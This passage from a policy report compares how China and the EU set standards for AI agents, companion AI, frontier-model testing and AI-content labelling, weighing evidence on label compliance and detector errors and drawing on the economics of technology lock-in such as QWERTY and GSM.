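Uncertainty also varies within AI. Programmers have written metadata into image files for decades, so a government that prescribes a metadata field runs little risk of choosing a method that soon fails. Nobody has comparable experience of testing AI agents. The study did not test whether the German result applies to individual subjects as well as whole markets. If it does, it is a much stronger reason to avoid early binding rules for agents than to avoid binding rules for labels.

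### Ways to stay current

**Performance requirements** age slowly because they do not name a method. Article 50 of the AI Act requires marks on AI content to be effective and robust, which will still make sense when today's watermarks are obsolete. Blind (2023), in *The role of the quality infrastructure within socio-technical transformations*, cites research that recommends performance standards with long compliance periods, so that firms have time to choose their own solutions. However, performance requirements leave firms less certain whether they comply. Lanhe, the fictional image-generator company, can measure the height of its lettering, but may not learn whether its watermark is "robust" until an authority examines it.

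**"State of the art" clauses** raise the required level as the technology improves, without anyone amending the law. Article 50 has one, since providers must take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If Lanhe adopts a watermark in 2026 that survives compression, and researchers publish one in 2028 that also survives heavy cropping, Lanhe will have to switch at some point, but the Act sets no date. An authority would have to decide afterwards when the newer method became generally acknowledged. A harmonised standard gives firms more certainty because the Commission cites a particular edition. The presumption of conformity stays with that edition until the Commission changes the reference, even if good practice has changed.

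**Undated references** allow a standard to change when a document it cites is revised. The Chinese standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, uses them. Under its clause on references, as translated by CSET, the latest edition of a cited document applies if the citation has no year. A committee that revises such a document therefore also changes GB/T 45654-2025, and companies that follow only the main standard may miss the change. Such a change matters little in a glossary of security terms, which is one of the documents cited, but would matter a great deal in a test method.

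Practice guides let Chinese officials add detail to a standard without changing the standard itself, as they did for labelling. Officials can also use them to test requirements before making them a standard, as they did with GB/T 45654-2025. According to SESEC, the secretariat of TC260 published a draft guide on consumer cameras in March 2026, and a proposal for a national standard based on it followed within weeks.

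Guides are less accountable than standards. The secretariat organises and publishes them itself, according to the foreword to TC260's draft *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a guide to the secure use of AI. Companies do take part, and the drafters of that guide include Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and two state banks. Despite their lower status, guides can still have practical consequences. The camera guide is the basis for testing under a planned government labelling scheme, so a manufacturer that ignores it may not get the label.

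**Scheduled revision** gives companies the most notice. China's rules call for a review of each mandatory standard within five years, but a review can leave the text unchanged. The June 2026 plan from the Standardization Administration of China, which launched the agent standard, has 29 projects. Of these, 24 are revisions, and every standard they will replace dates from 2014 or earlier, the oldest from 2003. AI standards may not wait as long for revision, since most of these standards cover machinery, which changes slowly.

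Non-binding documents are easier to revise. *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (China Daily, 2026) reports that China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. The first version came out two years earlier. Nobody has to comply with the framework, so the government can rewrite it without giving companies a transition period.

C2PA uses versions for the same purpose, and went from 1.0 to 2.3 in about four years. Companies decide when to adopt each version, so two products can both offer Content Credentials but support different features. A photograph signed in 2022 keeps its 2022 record. Software that checks these records must keep supporting old versions, or newspapers will be unable to verify their archives. No public authority has to approve a new version or consult those whose archives depend on an old one.

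### Binding rules for AI agents

China is drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software, while the technology is still changing quickly. According to Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), the standard covers products and services for the public. The article argues that risks have spread from what a model writes to what it does, such as leaking information, exceeding its permissions or misusing tools. It says the standard will turn broad safety limits into requirements that inspectors can test, while leaving room for innovation. The article comes from a telecoms industry newspaper, praises the lead drafter, China Mobile, and mentions no opposition.

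SESEC, whose staff attended TC260's meetings in spring 2026, gives a fuller account. The proposal covers agents that run on phones, computers, wearables or in the cloud and can use system or local tools to carry out operations. Its requirements cover:

- the agent's identity, its permissions and its use of tools;
- the data it collects, and protection of its inputs and outputs;
- human intervention in high-risk operations;
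- logs and continuous monitoring;
- blocking of abnormal behaviour, and emergency shutdown.

Participants disagreed about whether the standard should be binding. Some argued that the definition of an agent was unclear, the technology was immature, and binding rules introduced too early could hold back innovation.

The dispute over the definition has practical consequences. Imagine a phone assistant that books train tickets. It forgets everything when the user closes it and asks for confirmation before each payment. Whether it is an agent depends on whose description applies:

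| Source | What makes something an agent | The ticket assistant | A simple thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terms | Senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals | Yes | Arguably |
| Proposed Chinese mandatory standard | Uses system or local tools to carry out operations for users | Yes | No |
| Yicai, a Chinese business news service | Can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act on its own | Doubtful, as it keeps no memory | No |
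| Gardhouse and colleagues | Pursues complex goals independently, with limited human oversight | Doubtful, as the user approves each payment | No |

Yang (2024) quotes the first description in *AI智能体的安全挑战及应对建议*, a presentation on agent security, and the third comes from Yicai's *智能体互联网从概念走向落地* (2026). A vague definition does little harm in a voluntary document on terminology, because nobody breaks the law by misreading it, but in a mandatory standard the definition determines which companies must comply. A narrow definition could also let a company avoid the rules, for example by removing its assistant's memory.

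The EU's AI Act avoids the problem with a definition of "AI system" broad enough to cover most agents without amendment. However, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act still fits agents badly. Its performance measures, such as accuracy and consistency, suit a program that makes one prediction at a time better than one that plans and acts over many steps. Most of its duties also apply only to high-risk systems, and agents are not necessarily high-risk. Its requirements may therefore miss the risks that agents pose.

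The objection that the technology is immature is strongest for how agents connect to each other and to tools. Yicai reports that international protocols such as MCP and A2A are not generally accepted, and quotes a senior member of an industry ministry committee who says that the technical architecture for connecting agents is still unclear. Chinese officials seem to have accepted this point, since they published the first national series on connecting agents, GB/Z 185-2026, as guidance, which is weaker than a recommended standard. They made the safety requirements mandatory but left the connection methods, the least settled part of the technology, optional.

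Several of the proposed safety requirements would probably outlast today's products. An agent built in 2030 on a different architecture will still need a shutdown procedure and a record of what it did. The requirements on permissions and tool use are more likely to go out of date, especially if the final text describes how today's software handles them. Broad wording would last longer, but the requirements must also be verifiable, so the drafters need tests.

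Those tests are still being developed. In July 2026, four China Mobile employees submitted a proposed benchmark to the IETF, the internet engineering body. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out 55 metrics in four groups and several ways of testing, including simulated attacks. China Mobile, which leads the mandatory standard, was still proposing ways to measure agent security a month after that project began.

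The agent project has an 18-month schedule, the longest in its batch, so the standard is due around December 2027. Meanwhile, TC260 has published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard*. Companies can object to unworkable details in that guide before the drafters put similar ones in a binding standard.

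### Companion AI

The second mandatory project covers companion-like AI, meaning services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional relationship with the user. The definition of these services changed while experts were working on the standard.

In December 2025 the CAC published draft measures, reproduced by Huanqiu, for products and services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication and interact emotionally with people through text, images, audio, video or other means. The CAC and four other government bodies issued the final version on 10 April 2026. In City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, it applies only to services that offer *continuous* emotional interaction. An airline chatbot that apologises warmly for a lost suitcase might have come under the draft, but probably falls outside the final measures.

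Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) criticise the final definition in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, arguing that the measures need clearer concepts and do not make clear which companies they regulate. They propose a general definition followed by a list of examples, and separate duties for direct and indirect providers. Separate duties would help a company that only supplies the language model behind someone else's companion app see what it must do. The list of examples would need updating as new products appeared.

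SESEC reports that the proposed standard has a basic and an enhanced level and covers data security, content safety and risk management. Participants raised concerns about users' over-reliance on AI, child protection and the deletion of an AI's memories. Deletion is hard to specify because a service may already have stored a summary of a conversation when the user deletes it. The drafters must decide whether the summary must also be deleted and how an inspector could check.

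The measures took effect on 15 July 2026. TC260's experts had to significantly revise the standard to match them, and the leaders of its AI security working group expected approval for publication in April 2027. Companies therefore face at least nine months of legal duties without the mandatory standard meant to support them. China avoided this gap with its labelling rules by issuing the measures and the standard together. The gap for companion AI is shorter than the one that led the EU to postpone its high-risk rules, but it shows that a single regulator can also bring rules into force before the supporting standard is ready when the underlying concept is unsettled.

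### The most capable models

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many tasks. The AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations falls into this category. These developers must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". But as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament briefing. The Commission points developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead.

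Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models broadly, while the safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk. A developer that signs this chapter agrees to:

1. write a safety framework that sets out levels of risk and explains which levels it will accept;
2. look for systemic risks, always including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over the model;
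3. test the model for those risks, normally with help from independent outside evaluators;
4. decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and add safeguards or hold back the model if it is not;
5. protect the model from theft;
6. report its assessment to the EU's AI Office, and report serious incidents within deadlines that depend on the harm.

The code therefore prescribes much of the process but leaves the developer to set the acceptable level of risk. Two companies could find that their models are equally able to assist a cyberattack, and one could release its model while the other held back. The AI Office can question the decision, but it has no common pass mark like the 90% in China's GB/T 45654-2025. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the voluntary code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, while the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse.

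Signing is optional, and Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, has to show compliance in its own way.

A common pass mark would need a common test, which is difficult to write for rare but serious failures. Suppose an assessor wants to be 95% confident that a model gives a dangerous answer less than once in a million requests. Even if every answer in the test is safe, the number of requests needed is about:

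```
3 ÷ 0.000001 = 3,000,000
```

From 300 safe answers, the assessor could rule out only failure rates above about 1%. The calculation also assumes that test requests resemble real ones, but an attacker will search for the unusual request that produces an unsafe answer. Publishing the questions would make the test easier to repeat, but developers could then train their models on the answers.

Test results also depend on the setting. Gardhouse and colleagues describe experiments in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. A laboratory test that reproduced only the conditions in Anthropic's offices would not have revealed the failures at the *Journal*. Developers also update their models often, so a test result may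 describe a version that users no longer have.

China has not solved this problem either. In July 2026, its authorities had only started to build a safety benchmark for AI models (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

Bisconti and Galisai accept most of these difficulties but argue against waiting for mature methods. They write that without standards, a legal duty to manage risk remains a general principle. They propose that standards bodies start by specifying how to run and report a test. Laboratories would repeat the test with small, controlled changes, report how much the results varied, and check that the measured property stayed within a stated range, but they would not have to get identical outputs from a model. Where nobody knows the right safety threshold, a standard could require the developer to release the model in stages and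 monitor it for signs of harm.

This is a good answer for reporting methods, which would make companies' results easier to compare even if the tests soon changed. It is less convincing for pass marks. If the Commission cited a harmonised standard with a weak test, an unsafe model could pass and gain a presumption of conformity. The code brings no such presumption, so the AI Office can ask for better evidence as methods improve, but developers are less certain what will satisfy it.

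Waiting also delays a standard by longer than the methods need to mature, because the procedure itself is slow. EN 18286 took 41 months from the Commission's first request to its citation in the Official Journal. At the same pace, a request sent in December 2026 would lead to a usable standard for the most capable models in May 2030.

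## Are mandatory AI labels applied more often than voluntary ones?

Companies probably mark AI content more often when the law requires it, at least at the point of generation. The evidence is indirect because mandatory and voluntary labelling are measured differently. China's regulator publishes the total number of labelled items, but not the number that should have had labels. Researchers studying voluntary marking test a sample of tools or posts and report the share with labels.

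### China's official totals

Yu Yonghe, the official who described how the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) drafted its labelling rules, also reported their results after four months. In Geopolitechs' translation, he says that major generators such as Doubao and DeepSeek had labelled more than 150 billion items, and that platforms such as Douyin and Weibo had put notices on more than 220 million. Beijing's regulator later reported that 68 companies in the city had labelled 597 billion items at generation and more than 800 million in distribution, according to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026).

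The totals for generators include text, so most of the items are probably chatbot answers that nobody posted. The gap between the two totals therefore does not show that labels were lost before content reached the platforms. Yu also says that generators gave users more than 1 billion files containing labels, which is closer to the amount of content that could reach a social network. But users keep many files to themselves, and platforms also flag content that users declare to be AI-generated, so these figures do not give a compliance rate.

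Yu cites a survey of internet users, taken one month after the rules took effect, in which 76.4% had clearly noticed more labels and 60% thought the labels worked as an alert and helped them identify AI content. The secretariat of TC260, the committee that publishes the labelling guides, ran the survey, and Yu gives no sample size. The survey is reasonable evidence that labels became more common, but weak evidence that people got better at recognising AI content, because respondents judged their own ability.

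Yu says the main platforms largely comply, but he wants to move from "basic implementation" to "comprehensive and standardized implementation", which suggests that officials know of gaps.

### Ten months of enforcement in China

The Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL), a research group, describes some of these gaps in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a review of the first ten months. ByteDance's image and video generator Dreamina puts visible marks on free users' content but lets paying users get copies without them. The Labelling Measures let companies omit the visible label on request and do not forbid charging for this, but they require the metadata to stay in the file.

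In April 2026, regulators punished three services for labelling failures with warnings, correction orders and penalties for the staff responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). One of the three was "Instant Dream AI", a literal translation of Dreamina's Chinese name, which appears in GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026). Neither report connects the penalty to the paid removal of labels.

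Unlabelled videos also continued to circulate. A researcher for the publication ChinaTalk found many on the social network Xiaohongshu (Rednote) in February 2026. OCPL's reviewer found more there and on WeChat in early June, after another campaign had started. Neither took a systematic sample, so their reports show that such videos were easy to find but not how common they were.

Platforms also mistakenly label human work as AI-generated. Xiaohongshu and Weibo users complain of flags on text they wrote themselves, and digital artists find "may contain AI" notices on their own work. Some artists now livestream their drawing to prove that a human did it.

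Regulators have responded with repeated campaigns. In February 2026 the CAC ordered platforms to remove more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 items for missing labels, its first major disclosed enforcement action, according to *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026). The CAC then targeted AI in its annual "Qinglang" ("clear and bright") campaign series. *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (王, 2026) reported in July that the first phase had removed more than 14,000 AI products. In the second phase, authorities removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts, according to *China cracks down on AI misuse* (Xinhua, 2026).

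Only the February figures count missing labels alone. The later campaign also covered unregistered models, false information, impersonation and harm to children. Even the February figures measure how much the regulator did, so they would rise if it hired more inspectors while compliance stayed the same. OCPL compares the 960,000 items that one campaign cleared in two months with the more than 130 million videos that people upload to the Chinese internet every day. Most of those videos may not need a label, so the comparison does not show what share of violations the campaign caught.

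Some platforms have commercial reasons to go further than the state requires. Xiaohongshu handled more than a million cases of AI misconduct between January and April 2026, including over 800,000 AI-run accounts. OCPL explains that automated accounts threaten the human contact the network's business depends on, while platforms that earn money from traffic may tolerate more synthetic content.

### Voluntary marking before Article 50

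The best baseline for voluntary marking is a study done before Article 50, the labelling provision of the EU's AI Act, applied. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators chosen from search results, Apple's App Store and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They made at least two pictures with each, one of a PhD student and one deepfake, usually of Donald Trump, and searched the files for metadata, C2PA records and watermarks.

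They found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 generators (38%), though five of the 19 marked only some of their pictures. Nine generators (18%) put a visible label on the deepfake. Users could remove the label in five of those nine, by ticking a box or by paying, as at Dreamina. They could not remove it in the other four (8% of the 50).

Eight of the ten systems whose companies ran their own models used machine-readable marks, compared with 11 of the other 40. Many of the others relied on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, which offer a watermark, but the watermark was often missing from the finished pictures. The study gives a little-known app the same weight as ChatGPT, so although only 38% of the tools mark pictures, the share of pictures with marks could be much higher.

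Marking AI content when it is generated does little for viewers if social networks ignore the marks. In autumn 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of the 516 posts, or 33%. For a second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, Indicator posted more than 200 items in March 2026, and every platform except Instagram had improved.

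Meta sits on the steering committee of C2PA, the industry coalition, but Indicator found that the company did not seem to add C2PA metadata to files from its own generator. Instead, it used a metadata field from IPTC, a news industry body. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. By contrast, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models.

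### Since 2 August 2026

The largest study since Article 50 took effect, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. On 21 September the researchers uploaded 17 realistic images and videos from ten AI tools and checked a day later which ones the platforms had labelled automatically.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
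|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested |

The rise cannot be attributed to Article 50 alone. The March audit used tools from three companies and the September audit used tools from ten, and both tested few files from a single account on each platform. Article 50 also applies to generators and professional users, while platforms are covered by another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures very large platforms can take against systemic risks but does not require it. The grace period for older generators ran until 2 December, so neither audit could measure the full effect of Article 50.

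Platforms did worse with content that other people had posted. Rijsbosch et al. collected 10,722 posts in August and examined 500 of them by hand. Among 400 posts found through keywords such as "war" and "flood", they identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which (33%) had a platform label. With so few deepfakes, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 20% to 47%. The coders counted only content with clear signs of AI, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Most of the test uploads still had their original signals, whereas people who post deepfakes may have removed them.

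The EU's labelling code calls for providers to offer a public way to check content, and California requires large providers to offer a detector. In *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS report that seven of 13 major providers had no dedicated public detector after both sets of rules began to apply. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the images from its own generator. The Commission's first list of signatories had over 180 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), but Indicator counted only 82 signatories to the section that includes detectors.

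Signing the code now has more legal value because the Commission and the AI Board judged it adequate in July 2026 (*Watermarking*, 2026). But Article 50 does not require marks to be tested under a shared protocol or audited by an independent body (*Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026). Providers that fail to mark their output risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

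### Lost metadata and mistaken detectors

Metadata is equally easy to lose whether a government or a consortium requires it. Screenshots, file conversion and platforms can all remove it. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could still detect. Only TikTok consistently added its own signal. If a user saves a labelled picture from one network and posts it on another, there may therefore be no signal left for the second network to detect.

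Some people remove the marks on purpose. OCPL found removal tools on the code-sharing site GitHub and on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, despite China's ban on supplying them. Watermarks are more durable, but software that redraws the picture with another AI model can destroy them.

Without metadata or a declaration from the user, a platform has to rely on human reviewers or on classifiers, which estimate from the content itself whether AI made it. OCPL cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91% on fully AI-generated images but 55% when AI had changed only part of a real image. Other detectors lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from models they had not seen in training.

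Even a good detector makes many mistakes on a large network. Xiaohongshu receives about 9 million posts a day. Suppose that a tenth of them are AI content without metadata, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of human work:

```
AI posts caught:       900,000 × 0.90 = 810,000
AI posts missed:       900,000 × 0.10 =  90,000
Human posts flagged: 8,100,000 × 0.05 = 405,000
```

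One in three flags would be wrong. The network could raise the threshold for flagging a post, but it would then miss more AI content.

No regime sets a minimum accuracy for detectors. The EU's code discusses error rates but sets no limits, according to OCPL. People harmed by mistakes often have little recourse. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo had an appeal procedure for human work mislabelled as AI. YouTube lets creators remove labels that its detection system applied, which helps artists whose work was mislabelled but also anyone who wants to hide a deepfake.

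### How much difference does a mandate make?

The closest thing to a direct comparison is between two ByteDance products. In China, Dreamina adds visible marks for free users, while Seedance 2.0, which serves overseas users, omits them by default. Because the products differ, the comparison is suggestive at most. Indicator also reports that some providers committed to watermarking only after the EU and Californian laws took effect.

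The evidence from text is similar. Google started watermarking text in 2024 without being legally required to, while OpenAI built a text watermark and withheld it, according to *Watermarks Without Verification*. As Article 50 took effect, Anthropic announced how it would mark text from its model Claude (Uuk, 2026, *The Watermarking Era*). Some companies will mark content voluntarily, but a legal deadline seems to prompt others that have the technology but no commercial reason to use it.

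The large companies have the least room for improvement, since eight of the ten that ran their own image models already used marks in the 2025 study. Small apps have much more room, but they are harder for European authorities to reach. Of the 40 systems in the study that did not come from Hugging Face, only three had a provider in an EU country.

A mandate for generators also affects only the first of three steps. An automatic label based on metadata appears if the generator writes it, the metadata survives until the upload, and the platform reads it and shows a notice. With invented figures for the last two steps, and 40% of pictures marked at first:

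| | Marked at generation | Mark survives | Platform shows a label | Pictures with a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | 40% | 60% | 70% | 17% |
| Mandate for generators | 95% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Mandate for generators and platforms | 95% | 60% | 95% | 54% |

In this example, the mandates triple the share of labelled pictures, yet almost half remain unlabelled. China's rules cover both generators and platforms, so they should lead to more labelling than Article 50 alone, but the regulator has not published the figures needed to test this.

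### Do labels reduce deception?

Experiments on how people respond to AI labels have had mixed results, according to the literature summary by Rijsbosch and colleagues. Several studies found that labels help people recognise AI content and can counter misinformation, and that users generally want them. Others found that labelled fakes still influence people and that readers misunderstand the labels.

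A label's wording seems to affect how well it works. Fast Company Middle East describes a 2024 study in which labels on AI-manipulated media lowered belief in the claims, and words such as "manipulated" or "false" had more effect than labels that described only how the content was made. The Chinese standard requires the weaker kind of label, which says that AI generated or synthesised the content but not whether it is misleading. A stronger label would be unfair to an honest illustration, and a platform would have to judge every claim before applying one.

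Partial labelling can also make unlabelled fakes more convincing. Some of the experiments in the summary found that people believed misleading AI content more when it had no label, presumably because they expected anything fake to be labelled. But *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) points out that unlabelled content may still involve AI.

Suppose that viewers believe half of all fake videos when no platform uses labels. Once labels exist, they believe 30% of labelled fakes but 55% of unlabelled ones. If platforms label a third of fakes, as in the 2026 audit, viewers believe about 47% overall, only slightly below half. At 60% coverage the figure falls to 40%. Below 20% coverage, viewers would believe more fakes than they would without labels. These belief rates are invented, and the break-even point depends on them, but the example shows why a campaign that labels a few more videos may achieve little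 until coverage is high.

The same summary reports that labels can also reduce belief in true claims illustrated with AI, so a health authority that labels an accurate AI-generated video as required might persuade fewer people. Other studies found that engagement can fall when content has an AI label. Creators who depend on views therefore have a reason not to declare their use of AI, and to remove the metadata before they upload.

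## Do mandated standards lock in a technology?

A legal requirement can spread a labelling method quickly and also make it hard to replace. China's platforms have built software that reads the "AIGC" metadata field, and users hold many files that carry it. If somebody invents a better mark, the existing software and files will make it harder to adopt. Most of economists' classic cases of lock-in come from markets where no government chose the technology.

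### How a technology gets locked in

Lock-in usually depends on increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway if more of its connecting lines use the same gauge.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983; revised version published in 1989) models competition between two technologies of this kind. In the model, people arrive one at a time in random order, and half prefer technology A while the other half prefer B. Each person has to choose on arrival and cannot change later.

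Suppose, for illustration, that people value their favourite of two technologies, A and B, at 3.5 points more than the other, and that every earlier adopter adds 1 point to a technology's value. At first, everyone picks their favourite. But if A gets four adopters ahead, even people who prefer B do better by half a point with A. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead keeps growing. Each new adopter is equally likely to prefer A or B, so one technology will eventually get four ahead, after 16 adopters on average, but nobody can predict which. If B would have improved faster than A with the same number of users, the market may have settled on the worse technology.

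Arthur's main lesson for governments was that those with a clear favourite should act at the start, when a small push can decide the outcome. Once technology A is well ahead, a small subsidy for its rival B achieves nothing, and a large one may drive A out instead of restoring a balance. But Arthur acknowledged that a technology's eventual value may be hard to judge, and officials know least about it at the start.

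Lock-in is less likely when both technologies stop improving after a certain number of users. Arthur found that they can then share the market.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to the 1870s, when Christopher Sholes rearranged the letters on his typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. Within about a decade, other manufacturers had designs that avoided jamming. The main row of one rival layout, the "Ideal" keyboard, had ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the American industry was settling on QWERTY.

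David attributes QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was learned on QWERTY machines. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David also cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on the later Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

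*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the history of early keyboard competition. It found virtually no evidence that the QWERTY layout was worse than Dvorak, and concluded that QWERTY was about as good as any alternative. *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) similarly argues that national variants, such as the French AZERTY, are efficient answers to local needs. QWERTY is therefore good evidence that a standard can last for a century, but not that markets choose bad standards.

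Lock-in does not by itself show that anyone made a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, point out that a choice between two equally good options can be costly to reverse without doing any harm, and that a choice that was reasonable at the time can turn out badly. They count lock-in as a market failure only if people could have known about a better option and had a feasible way to adopt it, but did not.

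If watermarks become cheap and robust in 2030, China's 2025 decision to require metadata and leave watermarks optional would still not have been an error, because watermarks were too complex for many small platforms at the time. But it could be an error to leave the rule unchanged for years after 2030.

### Two firms and two formats

A small example shows how firms can get stuck with an inferior format. Two companies, A and B, both use an old metadata format that is worth 3 to each of them. A new format is worth 4. If both companies use the same format, each gains another 2 because it can read the other's labels. The table gives A's payoff first.

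| | B keeps the old format | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the old format** | 5, 5 | 3, 4 |
| **A switches** | 4, 3 | 6, 6 |

Both companies would be better off if both used the new format, but a company that switches alone reduces its payoff from 5 to 4. Once both have switched, a company that goes back alone reduces its payoff from 6 to 3. It is therefore stable for both to keep the old format or for both to use the new one.

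If the companies have to decide at the same moment, A's choice depends on the probability *p* that B will switch:

```
A switches:   6p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 2p
A stays:      3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p
```

Switching is better for A if *p* is more than one in four, so it needs only a little confidence in B.

In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner found that companies with the same preferences and full information do not get stuck if they can move one after another. In the example, if A switches first, B gets 6 for following and 3 for staying behind, so it follows. A can predict this, so it switches.

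Switching is risky when the companies are unsure of each other's payoffs. B might have built so much software around the old format that the new one is worth nothing to it by itself. Then B would get 2 from following and 3 from staying, so it would stay and leave A with 4. A already has 5, so it will switch only if it thinks there is less than a 50% chance that B is in this position. If B has similar doubts about A, both may keep the old format even though both would gain from the new one. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia. Where both companies want the change, they can solve the problem by talking to each other, which is one purpose of a standards committee.

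In practice, formats usually change gradually, which adds another obstacle. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, found that early adopters bear more than their share of the burden, because for a time they are incompatible with almost everyone else. The opposite problem, which they call excess momentum, can also occur when new users move to a new standard too readily and strand those who invested in the old one. With AI labels, for example, a newspaper's archive of signed photographs could stop working with readers' software.

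### When a mandate cures the problem and when it causes it

A government can end excess inertia by ordering both companies to switch by a fixed date. Neither has to guess what the other will do, and each gets 6 instead of 5. This works only if the new format is better for both. If it is worth nothing to B by itself, the order gives A 6 and B 2, and their total falls from 10 to 8. The order is also pointless if switching costs each company 1 or more, since that uses up the whole gain.

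A mandate causes lock-in when it still requires the old format after a better one arrives. In the example, each company then loses 1 for every period in which the law stays the same. The loss grows with the size of the improvement. If the new format were worth 7 by itself, a company would gain from switching alone, so all of them would switch without a mandate and each would end up with 9. Under a law that required the old format, each would lose 4. Mandates are therefore most useful for modest improvements that companies hesitate to adopt, and most harmful when the next technology is much better.

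Liebowitz and Margolis argue that people who lose from a bad standard have a reason to organise a switch to a better one. Under a mandate, companies that agree to switch must first persuade the regulator.

Much also depends on whether the law forbids other formats or only requires one as a minimum. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) includes converters and the use of several formats at once among the ways to make products work together. Suppose A can write both formats into its files at an extra cost of 0.5. It gets 4 from the new format and keeps the 2 from compatibility with B, for a net 5.5. That is more than 5, so A adopts the new format without waiting for B. A law that requires the old format but allows others alongside it permits A to do this.

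### One mobile standard or several

Europe and the United States tried opposite policies for digital mobile phones in the 1990s, reversing their earlier roles. In the 1980s the American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), had approved a single analogue standard, while many European countries had systems that did not work with their neighbours'.

*Standards in wireless telephone networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003) compares how Europe and the United States handled digital mobile standards. In 1987, operators from 13 European countries agreed to build networks to one digital standard, GSM, on the same frequencies. European law reserved spectrum for it, and ETSI, a European standards institute whose members' votes depend on their turnover in Europe, completed the specifications. Committees thus wrote the standard, and public authorities made it compulsory. In the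 United States, the FCC let the winners of its spectrum auctions choose their own technology. By 2003, three digital standards (CDMA, TDMA and GSM) each had nearly nationwide coverage there.

**Adoption.** Europe had more than 1 million GSM users by the end of 1993, before the FCC completed its first auction of the new spectrum in March 1995. Part of Europe's lead therefore reflects an earlier start. *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation* (Gruber and Verboven, 2001), a study of mobile networks around the world, found that a single standard considerably sped up the spread of analogue phones. For digital phones, an earlier version of the paper suggests that the benefits of competition to develop more efficient systems offset the advantages of a single standard. However, *Entry, standards and competition*, another cross-country study, found that standardisation sped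 up both the launch and the spread of digital phones. The size of any GSM advantage is uncertain because, according to the same study, the reasons countries launched at different times can bias such estimates.

**Prices.** A common standard lets manufacturers make phones and base stations in larger numbers, which lowers costs. But the same cross-country study found that operators competed less aggressively on price when they shared a standard than when they used different ones. The comparison with the United States does not show which effect was larger.

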